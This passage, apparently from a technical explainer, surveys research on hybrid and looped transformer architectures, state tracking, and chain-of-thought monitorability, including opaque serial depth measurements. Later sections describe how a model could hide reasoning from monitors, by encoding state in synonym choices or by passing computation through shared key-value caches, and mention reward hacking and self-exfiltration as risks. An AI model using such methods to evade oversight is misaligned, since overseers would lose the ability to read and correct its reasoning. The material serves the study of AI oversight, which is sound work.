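If the hybrid can express everything and memorising takes 100 times as many examples, about 8% of all tasks would have to be beyond the transformer to produce the measured ratio of 94.9 to 83.7. This is a rough figure, since Merrill and colleagues warn against taking the model's numbers too literally. Nobody has measured how common such tasks are in ordinary text.

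The link to unrelated benchmarks is weaker still. It assumes that a model that doesn't have to memorise cases for one task has more parameters left for others. But Merrill and colleagues conclude that their measurements fit best if tasks that a transformer can't express need more data but no extra parameters. In that case the hybrid frees no parameters for other tasks, and it should improve only on the tasks that the transformer can't express. The argument would then explain the MMLU result only if MMLU depends on such tasks.

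### Testing the explanation

The best test in the paper is the comparison of hybrids with and without negative eigenvalues, because nothing else differs, not even the number of parameters. Removing negative eigenvalues reduced accuracy on state-based recall almost to chance. If this kind of ability drove the gains on ordinary text, removing it should worsen performance on ordinary text too.

Allowing negative eigenvalues hardly improved the models' predictions. Merrill and colleagues measured prediction error on mathematics, code and general questions at seven model sizes. The hybrid with negative eigenvalues did better than the hybrid without them at four sizes and worse at three, including the two largest (errors of 0.717 against 0.714, and 0.669 against 0.667). Among purely recurrent models, the version without negative eigenvalues did better at six of the seven sizes. Merrill and colleagues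 acknowledge that this may conflict with the theory. They suggest that Gated DeltaNet may have some other advantage, or that the version without negative eigenvalues may be more expressive than is usually thought.

A later paper, *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026), gives some support to the second suggestion. It points out that the earlier impossibility proof for parity assumed exact multiplication, whereas real computers round their results. With suitable rounding, Gated DeltaNet can solve parity without negative eigenvalues. It can also solve all star-free problems (those without cyclic counting).

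Whether that beats a transformer depends on how theorists idealise attention. A transformer that uses softmax attention and keeps most of its numbers at fixed precision cannot solve some star-free problems. A transformer whose attention can pick out the best matches exactly, and whose precision grows with the input, can solve all of them and many cyclic ones too. Merrill and colleagues used the second idealisation for their theorems about hybrids, and there is no proof under it that the layer without negative eigenvalues adds anything.

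Mamba-2 provides a second test of the theory because its layers stay within TC0. In the same experiments, a Mamba-2 hybrid beat the transformer at every size up to 760 million parameters but lost at one billion, 0.698 to 0.682. The Gated DeltaNet hybrid beat the transformer at every size. These comparisons are less controlled because models of the same nominal size have different parameter counts. At the largest size, the Gated DeltaNet hybrid has 16% more parameters than the transformer.

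The gain could also come from more stable training. Sudden jumps in Olmo 3's gradients became more frequent as training went on, while Olmo Hybrid had few throughout. This stability would still be a benefit of the hybrid architecture, but it wouldn't come from the architecture's ability to solve harder formal problems.

### What the trained model can track

If greater expressivity explains Olmo Hybrid's gains, one might expect the model to be good at tasks that its architecture can express and a transformer's can't. The paper on the finer hierarchy introduces a benchmark, StateBench, that can check this. Its problems have four levels of difficulty:

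| What the program does | Example |
|---|---|
| Sets a variable once | let x = 4 |
| Replaces its value | x = 4, later x = 2 |
| Updates it from its own value | x = x + 5, wrapping around at a maximum |
| Swaps variables | x, y = y, x |

The model chooses between five possible final states. On the swap problems, both Olmo 3 and Olmo Hybrid did no better than guessing, even with only a few changes. On problems that replace values, the 7-billion-parameter models reached about 90% accuracy. These are their best results across six ways of writing the same problem.

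Hybrids with only 275 million parameters learned to track swaps over sequences of up to 256 changes when trained directly on such problems, so the architecture isn't what prevents Olmo Hybrid from doing it. Transformers trained the same way didn't fully learn the task even at those lengths. The difference between the architectures is therefore real, but training on trillions of tokens of ordinary text didn't teach Olmo Hybrid to track swaps. An evaluator can't infer from the theorem that the model has this ability, or from its failure that it would still fail after some fine-tuning, which the researchers didn't test.

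Much larger models had trouble too. Claude Opus 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and two GPT-6 models did well on the two easier levels, but fell to chance on the two harder ones when the input reached 10,000 to 64,000 tokens.

Some evidence suggests that the harder kinds of tracking matter in practice. The researchers took short Python programs from CruxEval, a test of code understanding, and counted the steps at which changing a variable could change the final output. In many programs, most steps were of this kind, as in the two harder levels of StateBench. This supports the assumption that real code contains such tasks, but it doesn't show that they are common enough to explain the gains.

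### After post-training

Olmo Hybrid kept its advantage over Olmo 3 in knowledge after post-training, but it was weaker at reasoning. After training on long written reasoning, it scored 80.5 on MMLU, compared with 74.9 for Olmo 3. It scored 55.2 against 57.6 on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, and 35.1 against 37.8 on the Omega mathematics test. A later version, trained to answer without long reasoning first, scored 10.1 against 23.5 on AIME 2024. Merrill and colleagues had reused data and methods developed for Olmo 3, and they expect adapting these to the hybrid would help.

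The scores also dropped sharply unless the researchers switched off two common software optimisations, apparently because small rounding errors build up as the recurrent state passes from token to token. With the state stored at higher precision, the model scored similarly even with one of the optimisations switched back on. An evaluator who runs a hybrid with default settings could therefore underestimate the model for reasons unrelated to what it has learned. Merrill and colleagues didn't compare the two models on safety evaluations, so it is unknown whether the change of architecture affects those results.

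## Looped transformers and the number of steps before each word

The recurrent layers in Olmo Hybrid add sequential steps by carrying a state from token to token. A transformer can instead add steps by running more layers. The proof that transformers stay inside TC0 assumes a fixed number of layers while the input grows without limit. But real inputs have a limited length, and a looped transformer can repeat its layers more times for longer inputs. Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, proved that the number of layers only has to grow with the logarithm of the input length to solve two problems that are probably out of reach at fixed depth. These are tracking any system with a finite number of states, such as the five cups, and deciding whether a path joins two points in a network (graph connectivity).

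### Sixteen updates in four rounds

Suppose someone makes sixteen swaps of the five cups. Following them one at a time takes sixteen steps. A model can instead merge all neighbouring pairs at the same time, then merge the results, as in a parallel scan:

| Round | Updates that each result covers | Results left |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1–2, 3–4 and so on, up to 15–16 | 8 |
| 2 | 1–4, 5–8, 9–12, 13–16 | 4 |
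| 3 | 1–8, 9–16 | 2 |
| 4 | 1–16 | 1 |

Each round doubles the stretch that a result covers. A layer can store a table of 14,400 entries that gives the result of merging each ordered pair of the 120 rearrangements.

In the proof, the vector at each token starts with that token's own update. In every round, half of the remaining positions fetch the result stored at the previous remaining position and use a lookup to combine it with their own, while the other half drop out. A looped model uses the same weights in every round, so it has to work out each time which positions remain. It does this by checking whether a running count is even, and Merrill and Sabharwal show that seven layers can do the division this requires.

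The full construction repeats a block of eight layers once per round and adds nine layers at the end, which makes 41 layers for sixteen updates. If every layer can have its own weights, four layers per round and five more are enough, or 21 in total. With this cheaper version, a 32-layer transformer has room for six rounds and can follow 64 updates. An 80-layer transformer has room for eighteen rounds, or 262,144 updates. (The paper's introduction gives 107 and 440,000, because it doesn't round the number of rounds to a whole number.)

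Doubling also works for connectivity. After successive rounds, the model has recorded which pairs of points are joined by a path of at most 1, 2, 4, 8 links, and so on. It doubles the length each time by checking, for each pair, whether some third point is within reach of both. With this method, 32 layers are enough for a network of 128 points. However, the construction is much further from practice than the result about updates, because it needs a blank token for every combination of three points, about two million in this case, and some attention heads that can see later tokens, which ordinary language models don't have.

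Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *Transformers, Parallel Computation, and Logarithmic Depth*, had already found the same pattern for chains of lookups. In their task, the model finds the previous occurrence of the current token, moves to the token after it, and repeats this k times. They proved that a number of layers proportional to log k is enough, and that a transformer of limited width needs that many if a standard conjecture about parallel computing is true. The transformers they trained also needed about that many layers to do the task.

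Extra layers are an unusually efficient way to solve these problems. A fixed-depth transformer that instead writes a number of reasoning tokens proportional to the logarithm of the input length can still solve only problems in TC0. So, if TC0 and NC1 differ, a few more rounds of hidden computation can solve problems that the same number of written tokens can't, once inputs are long enough. But under standard conjectures, logarithmic depth isn't enough for problems like evaluating the long spreadsheet of true-or-false cells.

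### How much depth trained models need

Merrill and Sabharwal also measured how much depth models need when they have to learn the task. They trained ordinary transformers with 6 to 24 layers on 100 million sequences of cup rearrangements, giving the correct running answer at every position. For each depth, they recorded the longest sequence on which the best model was still at least 95% accurate. The results fit a simple formula, where n is that length:

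layers = 4.8 × log2(n) − 15.8

The formula accounts for 93% of the variation. It implies that doubling the sequence length takes about five more layers. The next table compares the formula's lengths with those the proof guarantees.

| Layers | Length from the fitted formula | Length guaranteed by the proof |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 23 | 1 |
| 12 | 55 | 2 |
| 18 | 132 | 8 |
| 24 | 313 | 16 |

The trained models need 4.8 layers per doubling, slightly more than the 4 in the proof. The proof therefore predicts roughly how the limit grows, but it badly underestimates the limit itself.

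Width helps far less. With six layers, widening the vectors from 128 numbers to 1,024 raised the length from about 9 tokens to about 30, or about seven tokens per doubling.

This formula is the closest the theory comes to predicting where a transformer will fail on inputs of realistic length. It estimates that a 24-layer transformer will fail beyond about 300 updates, rather than showing only that it must eventually fail. But the estimate is for the best of several runs, with models trained only on this task. Olmo 3, which learned from ordinary text, failed even on short swap problems. For a general language model, the formula is better used as a rough guide to what the model might do after fine-tuning than as a forecast of its test scores.

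### Huginn and variable depth

A developer who wants more depth without more weights can run the same layers repeatedly. Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, trained such a model, Huginn, with 3.5 billion weights on 800 billion tokens. It has three parts. Two layers called the prelude turn the input x into vectors e. A core block of four layers then updates a state s as many times as the user chooses, and two final layers, the coda, turn the last state into a prediction:

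e = Prelude(x)

s_0 = random noise

s_i = Core(e, s_(i−1)), for i = 1 to r

prediction = Coda(s_r)

With r loops, each token passes through 2 + 4r + 2 layers, or 132 layers for 32 loops. The core receives e in every loop. Without e, the core's only input would be the state, and the result would depend on the initial state.

Geiping and colleagues drew the number of loops at random for each training step. The average was 32, most draws were lower, and a few were much higher. This trains the model to give sensible predictions at many loop counts. To save memory, they computed the weight updates for the core from only the last eight loops.

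Two earlier attempts failed. In one, the vectors at all positions became nearly identical. In the other, the model learned to ignore the incoming state, and its predictions were as good with 1 loop as with 32. So a looped architecture doesn't guarantee that a model uses its loops, and an evaluator has to vary the number of loops to find out.

The successful model does use them. MMLU and ARC-Easy, a set of simple science questions, both have a guessing level of about 25%.

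| Loops | Layers run per token | MMLU | ARC-Easy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 23.6% | 34.9% |
| 4 | 20 | 23.3% | 57.2% |
| 8 | 36 | 24.9% | 66.1% |
| 16 | 68 | 29.2% | 68.4% |
| 32 | 132 | 31.4% | 69.9% |

On GSM8K, the school mathematics test, accuracy rose from zero with one loop to 42.1% with 32. A version using weights averaged over late training reached 47.2% with 64 loops. The model wrote out its reasoning in these tests, so the loops improved each written step but did not replace the written reasoning.

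The useful number of loops depends on the input as well as the task. On a harder set of science questions, accuracy levelled off after 8 to 12 loops when the prompt contained only the question, at about 20 loops with one worked example, and at about 32 with 25 to 50 examples. An evaluator who finds the best loop count on short prompts may therefore set it too low for long ones.

Geiping and colleagues also trained a version that always ran the core once. After 180 billion tokens, it solved 2.2% of the GSM8K problems, while the looped model solved 10.2% at the same stage. Because the looped model ran up to sixteen times as many layers per token, the comparison shows that extra computation helps but doesn't show that loops are better than extra layers.

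### Ouro, Loopie and converted models

Later models loop less often. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025) introduces Ouro, which runs its whole stack of layers four times and learns during training how to distribute predictions over the loops. Its developers trained two sizes of the model on 7.7 trillion tokens and report that their results match models with up to 12 billion weights. Controlled experiments suggest that looping helps Ouro combine the facts it has, but doesn't help it store more.

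In Loopie, a mixture-of-experts model, each layer contains many alternative sub-networks and uses only a few of them for each token. In *Loop the Loopies!*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026) had the model repeat each layer before moving to the next, instead of repeating the whole stack. With three layers, the order would be 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3 instead of 1, 2, 3, 1, 2, 3. Repeating each layer did slightly worse at first but overtook repeating the whole stack after about 1.2 trillion tokens of training.

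| Model | Weights | Repeated part | Loops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huginn | 3.5 billion | middle 4 of 8 layers | variable, 32 on average in training |
| Ouro | 1.4 and 2.6 billion | all layers together | 4 |
| Loopie | 6 and 20 billion (0.6 and 2 billion active per token) | each layer in turn | 2 |

Developers can also add loops to an existing model. McLeish, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Pretrained Language Models to Think Deeper with Retrofitted Recurrence*, converted three transformers with about a billion weights each. For example, they kept the first four of TinyLlama's 22 layers as the prelude, dropped the next six, and used the remaining twelve for the core and the coda. They then continued training while gradually raising the average number of loops. The converted models had fewer weights than the originals but did better on mathematics when both were trained further with the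 same amount of computation.

*Closing the Loop* (2026) reports that running Qwen3-1.7B's layers several times refined its predictions only after further training, with a changed training objective and one learned number used to mix the input back in at every loop. But *From Growing to Looping* reports gains without extra training in models that developers had enlarged during training by duplicating the middle layers. Looping the middle of such a model could double its accuracy on certain reasoning tasks. Testing a downloadable model only at its standard depth can therefore underestimate what its weights can do.

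### Loops against extra layers

Running a layer twice takes about as much computation as running two different layers. Gao and colleagues argue that Ouro's larger model, with four loops, should be compared with an ordinary model of about 10.4 billion weights. For Huginn they give 112 billion, but they multiply all of its weights by 32, and only the 1.5 billion in the core repeat. Geiping and colleagues' own estimates for Huginn are about 32 billion for training and up to 50 billion in use. In either case, a looped model that matches a larger one saves memory more than computation.

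Schwethelm, Rückert and Kaissis (2026), in *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?*, measured the exchange rate. They trained 116 models that all ran 20 layers per token, with a core that repeated one, two, four or eight times. The more often the core repeated, the fewer distinct layers it had. A looped model predicted text about as well as an ordinary model with this many weights:

N_once + r^0.46 × N_core

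N_once is the number of weights outside the core, and N_core is the number inside it. The exponent would be 1 if loops were as good as new layers and 0 if they were useless. At 0.46, a block run four times is only as good as 1.9 separate blocks, though it takes as much computation as four. For example, a looped model with 410 million weights predicted text as well as an ordinary one with 580 million, but took as much computation to train as one with a billion. The gap was about the same size in a pair of runs with about twenty times as much computation. Computing weight updates from only the last few loops, as Huginn's training did, lowered the exponent to 0.38. Adding parallel channels between loops raised it to 0.65.

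Repeating layers can suit reasoning even if the model predicts text less well overall, a difference between tasks that average prediction error does not show. *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts* (2025) compares a four-layer model that runs up to twelve times with ordinary models of the same total depth. In both, accuracy rises with the logarithm of the depth. On simple building blocks of reasoning, it rises 1.19 times as fast for loops as for new layers.

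Looping can also reduce prediction error in mixture-of-experts models. *SMELT* (2026) compares looped and ordinary models with the same computation per token, total weights and key-value cache size. In one pair, the ordinary model has 12 layers, with vectors of 1,280 numbers and 192 experts per layer. The looped model runs its middle six layers twice. It offsets the extra computation with smaller vectors, of 1,056 numbers, and has 288 experts per layer to restore the number of weights. Across four sizes, the largest with 54 billion weights, looped models reached the same prediction error with 6.8% to 18% less training computation. The gains were largest on code. Using more than two loops brought no further benefit.

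Loopie's result looks similar, but the comparison is looser because it matched training time on the same hardware rather than the amount of arithmetic. Loopie's 20-billion-weight version overtook an ordinary 30-billion-weight model after about 600 billion tokens. Gao and colleagues estimate that it did about 1.4 times as much arithmetic in the same training time, because it needed less memory, which let the chips work more efficiently. For dense models, which use all their weights for every token, the advantage mostly disappears. In *Closing the Loop*, an ordinary model with the same computation per token as the looped one scored as well or better, and cost less to train.

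Developers therefore have an economic reason to loop twice but not thirty times. Even two loops could improve state tracking. A 24-layer model that runs its middle half twice runs 36 layers in total, and by Merrill and Sabharwal's formula, the twelve extra layers multiply the length of the sequences it can learn to track by almost six. This is a rough estimate, because they fitted the formula to models whose layers all had their own weights.

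### Sharing the cache between loops

A cap on loops per token may limit how much computation a model can do without writing anything readable, depending on the key-value cache. A looped model normally stores separate keys and values for every layer in every loop. As *LoopCoder-v2* (2026) points out, the cache then grows with the number of loops, which can make the model impractical on devices with little memory. With 32 loops, Huginn needs as much cache as a 132-layer transformer of the same width.

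Separate storage also limits how long a chain of computation can be. In loop 3, the current token can use only earlier tokens' results from loop 3. Information can pass to a later token or a later loop, but never back to an earlier loop. So however long the text is, a chain that doesn't pass through the written tokens can't have more steps than the number of layers one token goes through.

Geiping and colleagues let loops share storage to save memory. With four slots, loops 1 and 5 use the first slot, loops 2 and 6 use the second, and so on. Each new entry overwrites the old one. This did not make Huginn worse on a conversation test, where it scored 5.86 out of 10 with four slots and 5.63 with the full cache.

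Now take a model with eight loops and four slots. By the time it finishes a token, loop 5 has overwritten what loop 1 stored. When the next token starts loop 1, it reads the first slot and gets the keys and values from the previous token's loop 5. Information has moved from a late loop back to an early one, and it can do so again at every token:

token 1, loops 1 to 5 → token 2, loops 1 to 5 → token 3, loops 1 to 5 → ...

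Each handover adds four loops to the chain. The fifth loop only has to begin, because a layer computes its keys and values from its input. After 100 tokens the chain can be 4 × 99 + 8 = 404 loops long, although no token has gone through more than eight. The written tokens could be meaningless, since the chain runs through the cache.

Two other ways of saving computation can have the same effect. Huginn can stop looping early when two successive loops give almost the same prediction, which leaves the cache without entries for the skipped loops. Geiping and colleagues handle this by letting later tokens read the deepest entry available. If a new token's first loop also reads the deepest entry, it gets the result of the previous token's last loop. They also tried starting each token from the previous token's final state instead of random noise. This saves one or two loops per token and passes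 a whole vector forward without turning it into text.

None of this shows that Huginn does long hidden calculations. Its developers added the sharing after training, so the model was never trained to use these paths. Training processes all the tokens of a text in parallel, so every token goes through loop 1 before any token reaches loop 5, and the long chains don't arise. The same is true when the model reads a prompt in one pass. Huginn also tends to settle into similar states whatever state it starts from, which suggests that little of a borrowed starting state survives.

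To train a model to use such chains, a developer would have to process tokens in order, as with classical recurrent networks, and give up much of the speed of parallel training. Reinforcement learning may be an exception, because the model already generates its text one token at a time during that training. A model's opaque serial depth is the longest chain of steps that bypasses readable text. To work it out for a model such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which press reports describe as looped, an overseer therefore needs to know which loops share a cache and whether any state passes directly from one token to the next, as well as the number of loops per token.

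### Reading the state between loops

If the state after each loop contained something like a step of reasoning, an overseer could read those steps in place of a written chain of thought. *Latent Chain-of-Thought?* (2025) looks for such steps in Huginn as it solves arithmetic problems, using prompts that suppress written reasoning. It uses two methods to read the intermediate states. The logit lens converts a state directly into token probabilities, while the coda lens passes it through Huginn's final layers first. Neither method found much evidence of an orderly series of intermediate results. The study doesn't rule out hidden reasoning in a form that these methods miss.

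When it wrote out its reasoning, Huginn solved 25% to 38% of the GSM8K problems, depending on how strictly the test scored the answers. Without written reasoning, it did significantly worse, no matter how many loops it ran. At least in this model, the important steps still went through the text.

Geiping and colleagues tracked how the state changes from loop to loop instead of converting it to words. For many tokens, the state quickly settled to a fixed point. For some, such as a number in a mathematics problem, it followed a repeating orbit, and for others it drifted steadily in one direction, which the model might use to count loops. The state settled most slowly for the key words of a question. These patterns come from a few examples, and they show where the model does more computation but not what it computes.

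An intermediate state can contain information that does not appear when it is converted directly into words. In *Towards One-Loop Inference for Looped Language Models*, Zhao and Tang (2026) trained a small predictor to estimate a late state from the state after the first loop. They then either converted the estimate directly into an answer or ran the model's last loop on it first. In one experiment, they tested a research version of Inkling 2 Mini, a looped model from Thinking Machines Lab, on 128 questions that require following three relations in a row. Converting the estimate directly gave 77 correct answers, running the last loop first gave 115, and running all three of the model's loops as normal gave 124. The estimated state therefore held information that the last loop could use but the output layers could not yet express, and a monitor that only converted intermediate states into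 words would have missed it.

The same experiments show that the middle loops sometimes contribute little. On four language models with three loops each, skipping the middle loop and estimating its result kept accuracy within three percentage points of the full model in every test. In *SMELT*, the second pass mostly strengthens what the first began, attending to many of the same tokens and choosing many of the same experts. But a solver with 16 loops correctly completed 92.3% of a set of very hard Sudoku grids, and only 71.5% when Zhao and Tang replaced the 14 middle loops with an estimate. On hard mazes, the same shortcut lowered two other solvers' accuracy by half a percentage point or less. How much sequential work the loops do depends on the problem, so an evaluator can't infer it from the number of loops.

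## Why long reasoning has to be written down, and how to measure the exceptions

A looped transformer can take more steps by repeating its layers before each token, but an ordinary transformer can do so only by writing more tokens. Each token it writes is fed back in at the first layer, so the next pass can build on the result of the last one. Theorists have proved how much a given number of written tokens adds to what a transformer can compute, and safety researchers have used these results to argue that overseers can catch dangerous plans by reading the text.

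### What written steps add

In the shell game with five cups, a model can write down the new order after every swap. To work out the next order, it only has to look up the latest order and the next swap in the list, which takes a fixed number of layers. A million swaps therefore require a million written entries but no extra layers.

*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) proves that this works for every system with a finite number of states if the number of written tokens grows in proportion to the input. If the number of tokens can grow as any fixed power of the input length, transformers can solve exactly the problems in P, including the long spreadsheet of true-or-false cells. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) also proves the first of these results for models with a fixed number of layers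 and limited precision.

Both of Merrill and Sabharwal's results come from comparing transformers with a Turing machine, a simple model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on a long tape, moving one cell at a time. A transformer that writes t tokens can do whatever a Turing machine does in t steps, and a Turing machine can reproduce the transformer's work in about t² + n² steps, where n is the input length. The number of written tokens therefore plays much the same role as running time.

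In the proof, each written token records the symbol that the machine wrote and the direction in which it moved. The model has no separate copy of the tape, so it has to work out from these records what the current cell contains:

| Step | Cell | Writes | Moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | a | right |
| 2 | 1 | b | right |
| 3 | 2 | c | left |
| 4 | 1 | | |

At step 4 the moves add up to 1 + 1 − 1 = 1, so the machine is at cell 1. It last visited that cell at step 2 and wrote b there, so it now reads b. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) describes the same three operations: add up the moves, find the latest visit to that cell, and read off the symbol.

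The difficult part is comparing cell numbers. Attention takes averages, so at step i the model gets the cell number x divided by i, and i differs from step to step. Merrill and Sabharwal solve this with layer normalisation, an ordinary part of a transformer that rescales vectors to a standard length. From x/i and 1/i, the model computes

φ(x) = (x, 1, −x, −1) / √(2x² + 2)

The divisor i cancels. The dot product of two such vectors is 1 if the cells are the same and less than 1 otherwise. For cells 3 and 4 it is 0.997, but for cells 300 and 301 it is less than 1 by about 6 × 10^−11. Distinguishing that value from 1 takes about 34 bits of precision, and real models often use 16. The proof avoids this problem by assuming that precision grows with the length of the text and that attention always picks the best match. A real model would have to find earlier results in some other way, for example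 by restating them as it goes.

### Why blank tokens are not enough

A model can't get the same benefit from a row of dots as from written reasoning, because the dots don't depend on anything it has worked out. A transformer can process all the dots at once in the same fixed number of layers. They make the equivalent circuit wider but no deeper, and nothing passes from the last layer back to the first.

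Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding*, proved that padded transformers of fixed depth solve exactly the problems in TC0. Earlier work had shown that they can't solve problems outside TC0, so the new result was that they can solve every problem in it.

The proof uses the blanks as scratch space, one for each combination of positions. Suppose the question is whether more than half of all pairs of entries in a list match. With n entries, the model gets n² blanks, one per pair. At each blank, the model looks up the two entries and checks whether they match, and a later layer averages the results over all the blanks. A question about combinations of k positions needs n^k blanks.

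*Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* (2026) finds that the result doesn't depend much on the type of attention or the width of the model, but does depend on numerical precision. If each number has a fixed number of bits regardless of input length, padded transformers can solve only problems in AC0, the class for constant-depth circuits without threshold gates, which excludes even majority vote. *Looped Transformers* (2026) describes padding as extra workspace and looping as extra sequential steps, and a model can use both.

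A thousand dots therefore leave a transformer in TC0, while a thousand tokens that depend on earlier results can let it do a thousand steps of serial computation. Those tokens could look as meaningless as the dots, because the proofs only require that the model can use them.

### The argument for reading the chain of thought

Korbak, Balesni and more than forty colleagues, including researchers at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, used these results in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) to argue for overseeing AI through its chain of thought. In a transformer, information moves up through the layers and forward to later tokens. It can get from a late layer back to an early one only through a written token, so any sufficiently long series of steps has to pass through the chain of thought.

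The most severe risks, such as a model secretly copying its own weights to an outside computer, probably require a lot of planning. If that planning takes more steps than the model's layers provide, part of it has to appear in the text. Models learn from human writing and tend to use words in the ordinary way, so a monitor should usually be able to read that part.

The theorems support only the claim that the model has to write something. Whether people can understand what it writes is a separate question about what training produces, as Korbak and colleagues acknowledge. For example, recording the order of five cups takes seven bits, because there are 120 possible orders and seven bits can distinguish 128. A model could write a harmless paragraph and encode the order by choosing between two synonyms at seven places, and a later pass could read the order from those choices. This would satisfy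 the theorem, but a human reader would learn nothing about the cups.

*Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) divides monitoring failures into three levels: the text may lack the information, the text may contain it in a form that others can't understand, or a monitor may misjudge a clear text. The serial-depth argument helps only with the first level, and only for information that the computation needs. For example, a model planning to disable a security log may have to write out steps about file names and permissions without having to write out its motive.

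Korbak and colleagues distinguish between the necessity to reason in text and the propensity to do so. Much of the evidence that monitoring works comes from models whose written reasoning reveals their misbehaviour in phrases such as "Let's hack". A model rarely needs to write this to carry out the hack, so the theorems give no reason to expect such phrases to keep appearing. Korbak and colleagues say it's unclear how much of monitoring's current success comes from necessity, and they leave open whether the most serious harms require difficult reasoning.

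A model's need to write down its reasoning is a more robust basis for oversight than its willingness to be open. But the theorems don't give the length at which reasoning has to be written down. By Merrill and Sabharwal's measurements, a 24-layer transformer trained for the task can follow about 300 rearrangements without writing anything. To apply the argument to a particular model, an overseer needs to know how many steps that model can take between one readable token and the next.

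### Counting steps with gates

*Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, Google DeepMind, March 2026) proposes a way to count a model's sequential operations by breaking the model down into a circuit. Counting layers would be simpler, but researchers disagree about what a layer is, and one layer can involve many more sequential operations than another.

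The circuit works on numbers of fixed precision and allows two kinds of gate. One combines two numbers, for example by adding them, multiplying them or taking the maximum. The other applies a function such as an exponential or ReLU (which replaces negative numbers with zero) to a single number. Each gate is one level deep. Adding n numbers takes log2(n) levels, rounded up, because the circuit can add them in pairs, then add the results in pairs, and so on.

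Their worked example is a small network with one input, two hidden layers of four units each, and one output:

| Layer | Operations on the longest path | Depth |
|---|---|---|
| First hidden layer | multiply by a weight, ReLU | 2 |
| Second hidden layer | multiply, add four products in two rounds, ReLU | 4 |
| Output | multiply, add four products in two rounds | 3 |
| Total | | 9 |

The next step is to mark the readable nodes, which are the points in the computation whose contents people can understand. In an ordinary language model, these are the input and output tokens. The opaque serial depth is the length of the longest path that doesn't pass through a readable node. The count starts again at each token, so the opaque serial depth of a 10,000-token chain of thought is not the sum of 10,000 passes.

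Strictly, the definition uses the shallowest circuit that computes the same function, so it doesn't depend on how a programmer wrote the model. It also limits the circuit's size, because otherwise a huge table of every possible input and its answer would count as a very shallow circuit. Nobody knows how to find the shallowest circuit for a large model, but any correct circuit gives an upper bound, and all the published figures are upper bounds.

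### Gemma 3 1B

Gemma 3 1B is a small Google transformer with 26 layers and vectors of 1,152 numbers. If T is the number of tokens a layer can look back over, Brown-Cohen and colleagues' count for one layer comes to:

| Part of the layer | Depth |
|---|---|
| Attention | 53 + 2 log2 T |
| Feed-forward network, which transforms each vector on its own | 28 |
| Four normalisation steps | 68 |
| Two additions to the running vector | 2 |
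| Total | 151 + 2 log2 T |

Twenty-two of the layers look back over only 512 tokens. Since log2 512 is 9, each of them has a depth of 169. The other four can reach the whole text. Looking up the first vector, normalising the last one and scoring the possible next tokens add 48 more:

22 × 169 + 4 × (151 + 2 log2 T) + 48 = 4370 + 8 log2 T

The depth is 4,450 at 1,024 tokens and 4,490 at the model's maximum of 32,768 tokens, where log2 T is 15, so making the text 32 times longer adds less than 1% to the depth. The largest Gemma 3 model has 27 billion weights and a depth of 11,662, only 2.6 times that of the smallest.

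A depth of 4,490 doesn't mean 4,490 steps of reasoning. In the layers with a short window, the four normalisation steps, which only rescale vectors, account for 40% of the depth. The figure is more useful for comparing models than for estimating how far ahead a model can plan.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues also released software that computes the bound from a model's code in seconds. For the Gemma 3 models, its bounds are about 28% higher than those calculated by hand, because it misses some ways to shorten the circuit.

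### Recurrence, latent thoughts and memory

The same method shows how depth grows in other designs. In the next table, L is the number of layers, D the size of the vectors and T the number of tokens, of which T_cot belong to the chain of thought. The formulas leave out constant factors.

| Design | Opaque serial depth grows no faster than |
|---|---|
| Transformer with a readable chain of thought | L × (log T + log D) |
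| Recurrent network | (L + T) × log D |
| Latent chain of thought | L × T_cot × (log T + log D) |
| Unreadable memory kept between conversations | no limit in terms of L, T and D |

In a recurrent network with L layers and T tokens, a path can go up a layer at most L times and across to the next token at most T times, so its length is at most L + T. With a million tokens and a hundred layers, nearly all the depth would come from moving across tokens.

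In a latent chain of thought, as in Meta's COCONUT design, the model feeds its last vector straight back into the first layer as the next "thought" instead of turning it into a token. Each thought adds a full pass through all the layers, so 1,000 thoughts multiply the depth by about 1,000. Each thought also carries much more information than a token. In Gemma 3 1B, a token is one of 262,144 options, which is 18 bits, while a vector holds 1,152 numbers, or 18,432 bits at 16 bits per number.

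According to *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025), earlier work proved that looped transformers can do any deterministic computation that a written chain of thought can do in the same number of steps. In theory, then, a model loses no ability by moving its reasoning out of the text. In practice, *13 Arguments About a Transition to Neuralese AIs* noted in 2025 that no such model worked at scale despite considerable effort. (Neuralese is a nickname for reasoning in vectors instead of words.)

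The last row of the table covers models that store vectors from one conversation and read them in another. A model could retrieve a stored vector, work on it, save the result and continue months later, so the chain of computation has no fixed maximum length. If the model stores readable text instead, the memory adds no opaque depth.

### The comparison with mixture-of-experts models

Brown-Cohen and colleagues also suggest that mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token, are shallower than dense ones. Their software gave a depth of 4,096 for an untrained mixture-of-experts design with 11 billion active weights, compared with 11,268 for Gemma 3 12B. But the mixture-of-experts design has 28 layers and Gemma 3 12B has 48, so the depths per layer are 146 and 235. With 48 such layers, the mixture-of-experts design would have a depth of about 7,000, so layer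 count accounts for roughly half of the ratio between the two models.

The experts may not explain the rest either. The researchers evaluated the mixture-of-experts design at 512 tokens and Gemma at its maximum length, though length makes little difference here. Gemma 3 also normalises its vectors more often than a standard transformer does, which adds depth to every layer. A fair test would change only the feed-forward part.

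Engels, McDougall and colleagues (2026) later got the opposite result in *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?*, using the same software on the Gemma 4 family. They calculated a depth of 21,235 for the mixture-of-experts model with 26 billion weights and 13,750 for the dense model with 31 billion. They explain that the software counts a step that sorts tokens into batches for their experts. The sort only makes the program faster, so it shouldn't count towards the depth. Neither comparison shows whether using experts makes a model shallower, but developers who use extra weights for more experts instead of more layers will keep the depth low.

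### Redwood's rule for what counts as readable

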